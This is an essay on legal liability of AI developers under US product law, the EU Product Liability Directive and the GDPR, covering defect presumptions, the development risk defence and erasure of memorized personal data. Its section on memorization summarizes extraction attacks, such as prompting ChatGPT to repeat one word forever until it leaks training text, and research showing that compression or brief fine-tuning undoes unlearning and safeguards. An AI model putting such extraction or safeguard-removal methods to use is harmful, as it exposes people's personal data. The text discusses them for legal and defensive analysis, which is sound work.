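Section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) established strict liability for dangerous products. Comment k to that section makes an exception for products that are "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious injury but prevented a disease that was nearly always fatal. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and supplies proper warnings, and its benefits justify the risk.

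Comment k therefore protects a manufacturer that knows about a danger it cannot remove. A safety report that lists an unsolved weakness could help a developer's defense, both as a warning to users and as evidence that the developer had looked for a remedy. The developer would also need evidence that the model's benefits were worth the danger.

Courts have applied the exception mainly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices. California's highest court extended it to all prescription drugs in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), but many other states decide product by product. The most plausible AI candidate is a model that helps doctors diagnose a rare disease and makes errors that nobody knows how to eliminate. Doctors can read the model's published error rates and check its answers, much as they weigh a drug's side effects.

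A companion chatbot for teenagers is a much weaker candidate, since its benefits are modest and its users may not understand the warning. Another difficulty arises when a developer publishes a model's weights and criminals use the model to attack a hospital, because the hospital has neither benefited from the model nor received any warning. The danger was also partly avoidable, since the developer could have offered the model only on its own servers.

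### Warnings and recalls after release

Under the 1998 Restatement, a manufacturer that learns of a danger after the sale must warn people if a reasonable seller would. Courts consider how serious the risk is, whether the seller can identify the people who need the warning, whether those people are likely to be unaware of the danger, and whether they could act on the warning. The developer of a hosted model can reach every account holder in a day. An open-weight developer rarely knows who has the files, and a warning won't stop a user who wants the dangerous ability.

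The developer still has part of this duty. It can tell hosting platforms, companies it knows have built on the model, and the public about the defect, and it can publish a corrected version. Dated copies of those notices would show that it did what was still possible.

American courts seldom require a recall. Under the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if it carelessly handles a recall that a government agency ordered or that the seller started voluntarily. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), Michigan's highest court refused to make the manufacturer of an industrial press recall or refit machines it had already sold. So a developer is unlikely to owe damages merely because it cannot recall published weights. The plaintiff can still claim that the model was defective when the developer released it.

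### What the EU's new Directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive and covers products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 added products first supplied on that day, which the original wording had accidentally left out. Products already on the market, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, stay under the 1985 rules, and lawyers disputed whether those rules covered software. A hosted model could move to the new rules if it is substantially modified, because the Directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) treat such a product as new.

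Software now counts as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The recitals give AI systems as an example and treat their developers as manufacturers. The recitals also exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, and "the mere source code of software", so a European chatbot company could still argue, as Character.AI did, that the harm came from words and not from a product.

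Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, raised a related problem in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), an opinion the German parliament requested on the bill that would put the Directive into German law. She pointed out that whether a game or social network counts as a "product" or a "service" can decide whether a company is liable when its design causes addiction, depression or suicidality. She urged Germany to state in the law that it covers everything the country's civil code calls a digital product.

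Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical or medically recognized psychological injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for work is excluded, as is data used for work. The hospital in the opening example could not sue under the Directive, but a patient injured by the attack could if a defect in the model caused the injury. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by blaming criminals who exploited the defect.

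The hospital would have to rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault, so a record of care would again be a direct defense. Wendehorst notes that German courts can ease the claimant's burden of proof in such cases, or even reverse it. The European Commission proposed common rules for fault claims involving AI but withdrew them. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported renewed calls for legislation, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in the same month that EU lawmakers were split over it.

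### Open-source models

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a small research model would normally be exempt. A release is commercial if the supplier charges for the software or collects personal data for purposes other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Posting software on an open repository does not by itself make the release commercial.

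A company that gives its weights away can still be liable, because the Directive covers products supplied free of charge in the course of business. The Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service would struggle to call the release noncommercial. The release might also not qualify as open source. The recitals describe software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute, and some open-weight licenses restrict use. No court has yet applied this exclusion to a frontier model.

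A business that builds a noncommercial open-source model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects, and the original developer is not.

### Defects, disclosure and presumptions

A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the product's ability to keep learning. According to the recitals, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes, and a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing every possible side effect.

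The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but once the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the company to compile new documents from material it already holds. Judges can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them, so secrecy alone is a poor reason to refuse disclosure.

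Courts must also make several presumptions, all of which the developer may rebut. The right-hand column gives examples of records that might help it do so.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Evidence that could rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective | Independent tests of the same version |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury | The product was defective | Tests showing that it was safe despite the breach |
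| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective | Logs showing that the product did not malfunction |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | Evidence of another cause |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Failure rates and a reconstruction of the incident |

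The mandatory rules in the second row can include a duty to equip a product with logging, and the EU AI Act's documentation duties may also be relevant. The last row is the most important for AI. A claimant does not have to explain how a model works, or even how its features make causation hard to prove. The recitals give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can justify the presumption.

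Useful evidence is specific to the product and the injury. A log of the fatal conversation may show that the model never gave the advice in question. Minutes of a well-run safety committee prove that the company was careful, but the court does not have to decide whether it was.

### Control after release

Article 11 lists the grounds on which a manufacturer can escape liability for a defective product. One is that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. Developers of hosted models can rarely use this defense, because it does not cover defects that come from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control.

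A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, directly or through someone else. The developer of a hosted model clearly has this control, but it is unclear whether the developer of a model with published weights does. That developer can always post a corrected version, so on a literal reading it keeps control indefinitely. But under the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security update when installation is beyond its control, for example because the owner never installs it. Wendehorst calls the definition of control one of the Directive's weak points.

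If someone else retrains the model and distributes a dangerous version, the change may be a substantial modification, which would make that person the manufacturer of the new version. The original developer can then argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. The claimant would answer that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove.

### The development risk defense

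Article 11 also allows the development risk defense, which requires the manufacturer to prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was "not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". Izquierdo Grau (2024), in *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, traces the defense to thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies there. In his account, the manufacturer had run no clinical trials, so thalidomide is a poor example of an undiscoverable defect. A 1976 draft of the first directive would have made manufacturers liable even for defects that nobody could have found. The member states disagreed, and the final text of 1985 allowed the defense but let each state exclude it.

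The leading case is *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 1997. The British statute referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", and the European Commission argued that this let companies rely on their industry's usual practice. The court dismissed the action because the Commission had not shown that British judges would read the statute that way. But it made clear that the European standard is the most advanced knowledge in the world accessible at the time, regardless of what the particular company knew.

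The court's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, illustrated accessibility with the example of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes a discovery in Chinese in a local journal. A European manufacturer could hardly be expected to find it. Izquierdo Grau observes that machine translation and AI have made it much harder to plead such ignorance. For frontier models, secrecy is the more common obstacle to access. If a rival laboratory had a test that would have revealed the defect but never published it, the developer can argue that the knowledge was not accessible.

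Article 11's exception for software and updates within the manufacturer's control applies only to the argument that the defect arose later. The development risk defense remains available for software, including hosted models, but continuing control affects the date at which courts assess what was discoverable.

The Directive refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A developer could argue that it is enough to prove the defect was undiscoverable on the release date. The recital on this defense counts against that argument because it mentions only the period of control. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the bill that the German government sent to parliament in February, also counts against it. The bill uses the date on which the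 product left the manufacturer's control, or the date of the injury if control had not ended by then. Its explanatory notes conclude that a manufacturer in control must keep following the science and fix defects as they become discoverable.

Suppose a company releases a model in February 2027 with a flaw that no existing method can detect. That September, researchers publish a method that can detect it. The table applies the German bill's rule to two injuries.

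| | Injury in June 2027 | Injury in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Defense available | Defense fails |
| Published weights, if control ended at release | Defense available | Defense available |
| Published weights, if control continues | Defense available | Defense fails |

If control ends at release, the open-weight developer is better off in January 2028 because it can no longer correct the model. This gives claimants a strong policy argument for the literal reading, under which the ability to publish an update is enough for control. The developer can argue that this reading is unfair, because a new version does not change the copies already in circulation. Wendehorst sympathizes with the German rule but doubts that it complies with the Directive, which makes timing only one of many factors in judging whether a product is defective. She expects the practical difference to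 be small and mainly about the burden of proof.

### National exceptions and transposition

Member states may still make companies liable for undiscoverable defects. A state that already has such a rule must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026 to keep it. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defense that a defect was undiscoverable for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. A state that wants a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of product, justify it by the public interest and keep it proportionate. It must also wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could try to exclude the defense for companion chatbots, but probably not for all software.

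The German bill keeps the defense for AI but excludes it for certain genetically modified products. The reason given in its notes is that genetic engineering may cause harm that nobody could foresee during development, and that injured people should still receive compensation. The same reasoning could apply to frontier AI. Parliament passed the law in October 2026, and it takes effect on 9 December (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

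Austria is late in implementing the Directive. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. A directive binds governments and does not ordinarily create duties for private companies by itself. Until Austria passes its law, a person injured there would have to rely on the existing statute, which judges must interpret in line with the Directive as far as the statute's wording allows.

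### Undiscoverable and unfixable defects

The development risk defense covers defects that nobody could have discovered, but not known dangers that nobody can remove. Two older cases under the 1985 directive show how much this distinction matters.

In 1995 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a refillable mineral water bottle that exploded and injured a child. The cause was a hairline crack. The bottling company said that even the most advanced inspection would not have found it. The court rejected the defense because the industry already knew that refillable bottles could have such cracks, so the danger was discoverable even if the crack in this bottle was not.

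An English judge reached a similar result in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). More than a hundred patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known for years that some donated blood carried the infection, but for much of the period no test could identify which. Mr Justice Burton held the blood defective because the public was entitled to expect clean blood, and he rejected the defense. In his view, a producer that knows of a risk and keeps supplying the product does so at its own risk, even if it cannot tell which items are dangerous.

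A district court in Amsterdam took a different view in 1999, in the case of a patient infected with HIV through a transfusion. The donor had given blood so soon after becoming infected that the available test could not detect the virus. The court found the blood defective but allowed the defense, although doctors knew that such infections could go undetected. Burton declined to follow this decision. The German and English approach fits the purpose of the defense better, because a company that knows the general danger can account for it in the price, insure against it or stop selling the product.

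These cases are a close match for AI. A developer whose own tests show a failure rate knows that some conversations will go wrong, just as a bottler knows that some bottles crack, even if the developer cannot tell which conversations they will be.

Suppose a company hosts a home health assistant that, in rare conversations, recommends a fatal combination of medicines, and a user dies. No test available at the time could have revealed this. The company's best evidence would be an archived copy of the exact model, which an independent expert could examine with the methods that existed then, and a dated survey of published research. The company's own diligence matters little because the standard is objective, so a less careful competitor whose model had the same fault could use the same defense if it could prove the same facts.

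The claimant would describe the defect more broadly, arguing that everybody knew language models sometimes give dangerous medical advice, so the danger was known even if this instance of it was not. The outcome may depend on how broadly the court defines the defect. If the court defined it as AI sometimes behaving unexpectedly, no AI developer could ever use a defense that the legislature chose to keep. Almost every failure would count as new if the defect were defined as the exact sentence the assistant produced.

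A workable middle course is to ask whether the best available knowledge would have shown that this model posed this kind of danger. A company whose tests had already found other harmful medication advice would probably lose. The defense would still cover kinds of failure that nobody had observed or had a way to look for. Izquierdo Grau, writing about the 2022 proposal, wanted to abolish the defense for AI or interpret it very narrowly, because he feared that manufacturers would use unpredictability to escape liability. Defining the defect as a kind of danger would prevent much of that without changing the law.

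Now suppose that the company's safety report lists unsolved problems. One is that the assistant's protections against encouraging self-harm weaken during very long conversations, and the report records several remedies that the engineers tried without success. A teenager is later seriously injured after such a conversation. The report is honest and detailed, and it proves that the company took the problem seriously.

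The entry also supplies most of the claimant's case, because it identifies the weakness, helps to show that the weakness caused the injury, and proves that the company had discovered it before the injury. The development risk defense then fails. No other ground in Article 11 covers a defect merely because nobody knows how to fix it, and publishing the entry as a warning does not make the product safe. In an American court, the same entry might support an argument under comment k or help to show reasonable care.

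Leaving the entry out would rarely have protected the company from liability. If researchers elsewhere had described the weakness, the defense would fail under the objective standard, whatever the report contained. If the company alone had found it, the experiment would show that existing methods could discover it, and the court could order the company to disclose the results. The company would keep the defense only if neither it nor anyone else could have found the weakness.

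The company can still deny that the assistant was defective. An adult who spends hours deliberately breaking down a model's safeguards may not be entitled to expect them to hold, whereas a distressed teenager using the product normally has a much stronger claim. Evidence of how difficult the attack was and how often it succeeded would help distinguish these cases.

It is less certain whether the lack of a remedy also counts at this stage. Burton considered it irrelevant to what the public may expect. Another English judge disagreed in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a fractured hip implant, and held that courts may consider whether a risk was avoidable. Neither ruling binds EU courts. If those courts follow *Wilkes*, the company's failed attempts at a remedy would be relevant to whether the assistant was defective, even though they cannot support the development risk defense.

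## Data protection law and personal data that cannot be removed from a model

Under the Product Liability Directive, a person whose data an AI system has corrupted normally has to prove that the system was defective. The GDPR instead requires a company that handles personal data to be able to prove that it follows the rules, even if nobody has complained. Keeping records of care is therefore a legal duty as well as a way to prepare a defense.

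A company's records of the care it took protect it better against claims over stolen data than against claims that it failed to delete someone's data when required. After a theft, it can defend itself by showing that its security was appropriate. Deletion is a problem for AI developers because a model can memorize personal details during training, and nobody has a cheap and reliable way to remove them.

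### What a company must be able to prove

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) applies mainly to the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A developer that collects web pages containing names and addresses to train a model is a controller. A business that offers the model to its customers may be one too.

Article 5 sets out basic principles, such as using no more personal data than necessary, and makes the controller responsible for showing that it follows them, which lawyers call accountability. Article 24 extends this duty to the rest of the regulation. The controller must take appropriate measures, be able to show that its processing complies, and update the measures when necessary.

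Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that suits the risk, given the state of the art, the cost, and how likely and severe the harm would be. Article 25 applies similar criteria to the design of the processing, starting when the controller chooses its methods. Before training a model, a developer therefore has to consider how to keep personal data out of it. This test resembles Hand's formula for negligence, except that the company must prove it weighed these factors properly.

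Article 35 of the GDPR requires the controller to write an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, evaluates the risks and lists the planned safeguards. If a developer was required to write one before training but did so only after a lawsuit began, it has broken Article 35, and the late assessment is poor evidence that it took care earlier.

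### Proving that security was appropriate

In July 2019 Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the National Revenue Agency's computers and published personal data online. The breach affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared someone might use the data to blackmail, assault or kidnap her. The agency produced documents describing its precautions. The first court dismissed her claim because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security.

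In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that the controller must prove its security measures were appropriate. Victims cannot see inside the company's systems, so putting the burden of proof on them would have made the right to compensation largely ineffective. The court also held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, because the GDPR requires controllers to manage risk, not eliminate it.

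National courts must examine which security measures the company took, how it applied them and what effect they had in practice. A written security policy shows only what the company intended. Records of software updates, access controls and simulated attacks are more useful, because they show that the company followed the policy. An expert's report cannot automatically settle the question, and a court may not need one if an independent authority has recently reviewed the measures.

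The agency also argued that it was itself the victim of a crime. The CJEU held that this does not excuse a controller whose own breach of the GDPR made the attack possible. A controller with poor security can still escape liability by proving that its failings did not cause the damage, for example because the hackers used a route that better security would not have closed.

Irreversibility matters most in deciding whether victims of a leak have suffered damage, because they may wait years to learn whether anyone will misuse their data. *Cybercrime* (2023), the CJEU's press release on a leak from a Bulgarian agency, states that the fear of misuse can itself be compensable damage, though the national court must check that the fear is well founded. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in a case about scraped Facebook profiles that losing control of personal data is already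 damage, and suggested that about €100 might be adequate. Such sums are small for each person, but if all 6 million people in the Bulgarian case had won €510, the agency would have owed about €3 billion.

### Damages and presumed fault

Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for damage they suffer because of an infringement of the regulation. The controller is exempt from liability if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

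Those words could mean strict liability with a narrow exception, but the CJEU interpreted them differently a week after the Bulgarian ruling. Case C-667/21, *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein*, concerned a medical service that assesses patients for health insurers and had processed a report on the health of one of its own employees. According to *Article 82 GDPR* (2024), by the Dutch law firm Houthoff, the court held that liability requires fault, but that courts presume fault unless the controller disproves it. The court also held that how badly the controller behaved does not affect compensation for non-material damage such as distress.

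*One two three fault* (2024), a commentary on the ruling, objects that the regulation never mentions fault and that the new requirement makes cross-border cases less predictable. The objection is persuasive as a reading of the text, but the requirement may change little in practice, because in the Bulgarian case the court had already strictly limited the exemption to damage that the controller can show is not attributable to it.

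The decision in C-741/21 confirms that the exemption is narrow. A German lawyer told the legal publisher juris to stop using his data for marketing, but it kept sending him advertisements. Lambert (2026) recounts in *Art 82 (1) GDPR* that juris replied that it had a system for handling such objections, that individual employees had made mistakes, and that preventing every mistake would cost too much. The CJEU held that blaming an employee is not enough, because the controller must ensure that its staff carry out instructions correctly. A developer that proves it had a good deletion procedure must also prove that the procedure worked in the claimant's case, or that the failure did not cause the damage.

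Records of care are most valuable when the legal duty is to take reasonable care. If a developer proves that its security was appropriate, it has not infringed Article 32 of the GDPR, and a claim based on poor security fails without any need for the exemption. But if the developer trained a model on a woman's medical history without any legal basis, minutes showing that its lawyers debated the matter for weeks would not supply one. They would also do little to show that the developer was not responsible for the damage, since it chose to use the data.

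### What care is worth when a regulator sets a fine

National data protection authorities can fine a controller whether or not anyone has sued. The leading case on fault, the CJEU's *Case C-807/21* (2023), involved Deutsche Wohnen, a large German landlord. The company kept tenants' documents in an electronic archive with no proper means of removing those it no longer needed. When Berlin's regulator told it to delete them, the company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons. The regulator fined it more than €14 million.

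The CJEU held that a company is liable for infringements by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, and that the regulator does not have to identify the individual responsible. But *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines* (Pingen, 2024) explains that a fine requires an intentional or negligent infringement. A company is at fault in this sense if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if its managers knew nothing about the conduct. The archive's inability to delete files does not show a lack of fault if the company chose the archive and kept using it after a warning.

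Article 83(2) then tells regulators what to weigh in deciding whether to impose a fine and how large it should be. The factors include:

- whether the infringement was intentional or negligent;
- the controller's technical and organizational measures under Articles 25 and 32;
- what the controller did to reduce the damage;
- how far it cooperated with the authority, and whether it reported the infringement itself;
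- any earlier infringements, and whether it followed an approved code of conduct.

Good records can support the company on nearly all of these points, but they cannot reduce compensation in the same way. In the juris case, the court held that the criteria for fines do not apply to damages, because Article 82 exists to compensate victims, not to punish. A carefully documented mistake might therefore bring a small fine but still require the company to compensate every victim in full.

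The maximum fine depends on the rule the company broke. For security, design and impact assessments, it is €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For the basic principles and people's rights, including the right to erasure, it is €20 million or 4 percent. A developer with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million for poor security and up to €1.2 billion for refusing to erase data.

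### How a model memorizes personal data

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in its training text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct continuations more likely. The model mostly learns general patterns this way. But if a passage appears many times, or if the model is large enough to fit rare details, it can also learn an exact sequence, such as a name followed by a phone number, well enough to reproduce it.

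Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that OpenAI's GPT-2 could reproduce personal data from its training set. They generated text with the model, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorized and confirmed that more than 600 were copies of training data. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document. Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, later told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually stopped and began to produce training text. With about $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages.

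The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, cites both studies in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) and concludes that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it. Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection commissioner had argued that language models store no personal data, because they keep only mathematical relationships between fragments of text. The EDPB's view fits the experiments better, because a phone number that someone can reliably retrieve is still in the model in any sense that matters to its owner, whatever its mathematical form. In November 2025, a Munich court similarly ruled in a copyright case against OpenAI that the company's models contained song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce.

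### The records that support a claim of anonymity

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer that proves its model is anonymous has no personal data in the model to erase. Under the EDPB's test, the chances of extracting personal data used in training directly from the model and of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident, must both be insignificant. The regulator considers every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have the model.

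An internal model that only employees can use may therefore pass with less testing than one that anybody can download. For example, a filter that blocks phone numbers makes them harder to obtain through queries, but it doesn't stop someone who has the weights from extracting the numbers directly.

The EDPB expects regulators to base their decision largely on documents, ideally including:

- the impact assessment, or the reasons for not making one, and any advice from the company's data protection officer;
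- the measures taken for each source of training data, and the analysis of possible attacks behind them;
- evidence that the model should resist known attacks, including the ratio of training data to parameters;
- reports on who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results;
- what the developer told users and other companies about the remaining risks.

This list is unusually specific about what a record of care should contain, but meeting every item does not guarantee success, because passing a test proves resistance only to the attack it simulates. If the regulator cannot conclude from a company's records that it took effective measures, the company may also have broken its accountability duty under Article 5(2), so poor documentation can itself be an infringement.

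### Why deletion requires retraining, and what unlearning leaves behind

Each training document slightly changes a huge number of a model's parameters. These parameters also hold what the model learned from everything else, and every later adjustment depends on the earlier ones. The model therefore has no equivalent of a database row, which a developer can delete without affecting the other rows. Nor can the developer work out what the model would have been like without one document and subtract the difference.

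Retraining from scratch without the document removes its influence completely, but a large training run can cost tens of millions of dollars or more. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed splitting the data into separate parts and training a smaller model on each, so that the developer has to retrain only the model trained on the deleted document. The method has to be in place before training, and it is a poor fit for a single large language model because each smaller model would have far less data to learn from.

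Most unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model until it stops giving the unwanted answers. Recent experiments show that much of the information often survives:

- Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods that try to preserve the model's other abilities. The models kept on average 21 percent of the knowledge they should have lost. After compression to four bits per parameter, a common way of running models on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83 percent.
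- Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had suppressed and then asked about different ones. The models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy, although the first set of facts gave no clues to the second.
- Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that leading methods of removing hazardous knowledge failed within 16 steps of further training.

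The compression result is the most awkward for a developer that claims its model is anonymous. Unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities change its parameters very little, and compression, which rounds those parameters, can cancel the change. Users compress models to save money, so the knowledge can return without anyone intending an attack. A developer that tested only the uncompressed version would have a misleading record. However, much of this research used news articles, books or scientific knowledge, so the percentages do not measure how often a particular person's address would come back.

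There is also evidence that better removal is possible. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote, Infanger and colleagues (2025) first suppressed the unwanted knowledge, then trained a partly randomized copy of the model to imitate the result. In small language and arithmetic experiments, this was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent as much computing power. That is still a lot of computing power, but if the method works on large models, developers will find it harder to say that full retraining is the only reliable option.

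### Whether impossibility excuses a failure to erase

Suppose a developer trained a chatbot on web pages that included a woman's name, home address and medical history. She finds that a certain prompt makes the chatbot reveal them, and asks the developer to erase them. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the controller must erase personal data "without undue delay" if, for example, it processed the data unlawfully or the person has successfully objected to its use. The developer answers that no technology can remove her data from the model at a reasonable cost.

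Article 17 mentions available technology and cost only in its second paragraph, which covers a controller that has made the data public. That controller must erase the data and also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. Technology and cost determine which steps are reasonable. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from the Irish Data Protection Commission, also connects technology and cost to the duty to tell other controllers.

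| Duty | Do technology, cost or effort limit it? |
|---|---|
| Design processing to protect data (Article 25) | Yes |
| Keep data secure (Article 32) | Yes |
| Erase the data (Article 17(1)) | No such wording |
| Tell other controllers about a request to erase published data (Article 17(2)) | Yes |
| Tell recipients that the data has been erased (Article 19) | Yes, if telling them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort |

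The pattern suggests that the omission of an exception for impossible erasure from Article 17(1) was deliberate. Article 17(3) lists exceptions for purposes such as free expression, public health and legal claims. It also exempts research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair, but this does not cover cases where only the erasure itself is impossible. Germany's data protection statute excuses companies from some erasures that the method of storage makes impossible or disproportionately difficult, but only for data they do not process automatically, such as paper files.

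The developer could rely on Article 11, which suspends several rights, including erasure, if the controller proves that it cannot identify the person in its data. The woman can defeat this argument by supplying the prompt that reveals her details. The EDPB suggests that developers let people submit such prompts, so that staff can reproduce the problem and try unlearning methods.

Personal data can be erased from a model by retraining the model without that data or by deleting the model. A developer who argues that the law cannot demand the impossible therefore means that both options cost too much. The developer also created the difficulty when it chose the training data and method, at a time when Article 25 of the GDPR already required it to consider people's rights.

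Proportionality is a better argument, because destroying a model that millions of people use over one address would seem excessive if a filter could keep the address from appearing. Developers already rely on filters. According to an April 2024 complaint by the Austrian privacy group noyb, a public figure asked OpenAI to correct or erase a false birth date, and the company said it could block answers about him but not correct the date. Blocking keeps most users from seeing the data, but the data stays in the model, so blocking is hard to call erasure.

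Cost is therefore more likely to affect the remedy than to decide whether the company broke the law. The EDPB says regulators choosing corrective measures may consider technical and financial feasibility, the seriousness of the infringement, the risk to people and the amount of data involved. The developer's most useful records would show that it tried to keep such data out, which unlearning methods it tested, what retraining would cost, and when it will train a replacement without the woman's data.

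If the developer has published the weights, it must still erase its own copy. For copies that other people hold, it can argue that its duty is to inform those people, which is the only duty in Article 17 that depends on technology and cost. Dated notices, like those a manufacturer sends about a defect, would show that it had informed them, but the woman's address would remain in any copy that someone kept.

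### When a regulator can order deletion of a model

If a developer processed personal data unlawfully, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) expects the regulator to respond proportionately. The regulator might fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed training data. If partial erasure is impossible, the regulator may order the developer to delete the whole dataset, the model, or both. The EDPB says the regulator may also consider remedies such as retraining, so a developer with a credible plan to retrain has a better chance of keeping its model in the meantime.

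A business that adopts someone else's model has to make its own checks. It should look at where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found that the developer broke the law. The higher the risk to the people in the data, the more thorough the checks must be. A developer's declaration that its system complies with data protection law may count as evidence, but it is not conclusive.

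If a developer trained a model unlawfully and then made it truly anonymous, the earlier infringement should not affect later use of the model, though a regulator could still punish the original training. Proof of anonymity is therefore valuable to a developer whose training may have been unlawful, and regulators have good reason to examine it skeptically.

### The Italian case against OpenAI

Italy has issued the only final GDPR fine on a generative AI service so far, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In a November 2024 decision, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a public information campaign. The Garante had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failed to inform people properly, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog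 fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

In March 2025, a Rome court suspended the decision by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, to fine OpenAI €15 million under the GDPR. It annulled the decision on March 18, 2026, and published its full reasoning in May. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT but set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, so the court held that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, according to Rijo's *Italian court annuls €15M OpenAI GDPR fine on jurisdictional grounds* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) stresses that the court did not find OpenAI innocent.

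The ruling gives other developers no guidance on whether training on scraped personal data is lawful or how much credit they should get for keeping careful records. But it shows that a company can defeat a fine without proving that it took care.

### The proposed amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the package's AI Act amendments on May 7, 2026 (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026), but the GDPR amendments have moved more slowly.

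One disputed proposal from the Commission would specify that information is not personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if somebody else could. A developer might then argue that its model's parameters are not personal data in its hands. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of this change from an early draft by the Council, which represents the member states. But the text that the Council published on June 22 kept the change and added a safeguard for pseudonymized data that a company passes to others, according to the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York (EACCNY, 2026).

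The Commission's proposal would also require developers to remove sensitive data, such as health information, that they find in a training set or model despite their efforts to keep it out. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could instead prevent the model from using the data in its answers or disclosing it to others.

For this kind of data, that would give developers something close to the excuse that Article 17(1) lacks. But the proposed rule is an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, so the woman in the example could argue that her separate right to erasure still applies. A developer that hosts its model could try to satisfy the rule with filters and records showing that they work. This would be much harder for an open-weight developer, because users can remove the filters.

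## What the EU AI Act's required records do for a developer after harm

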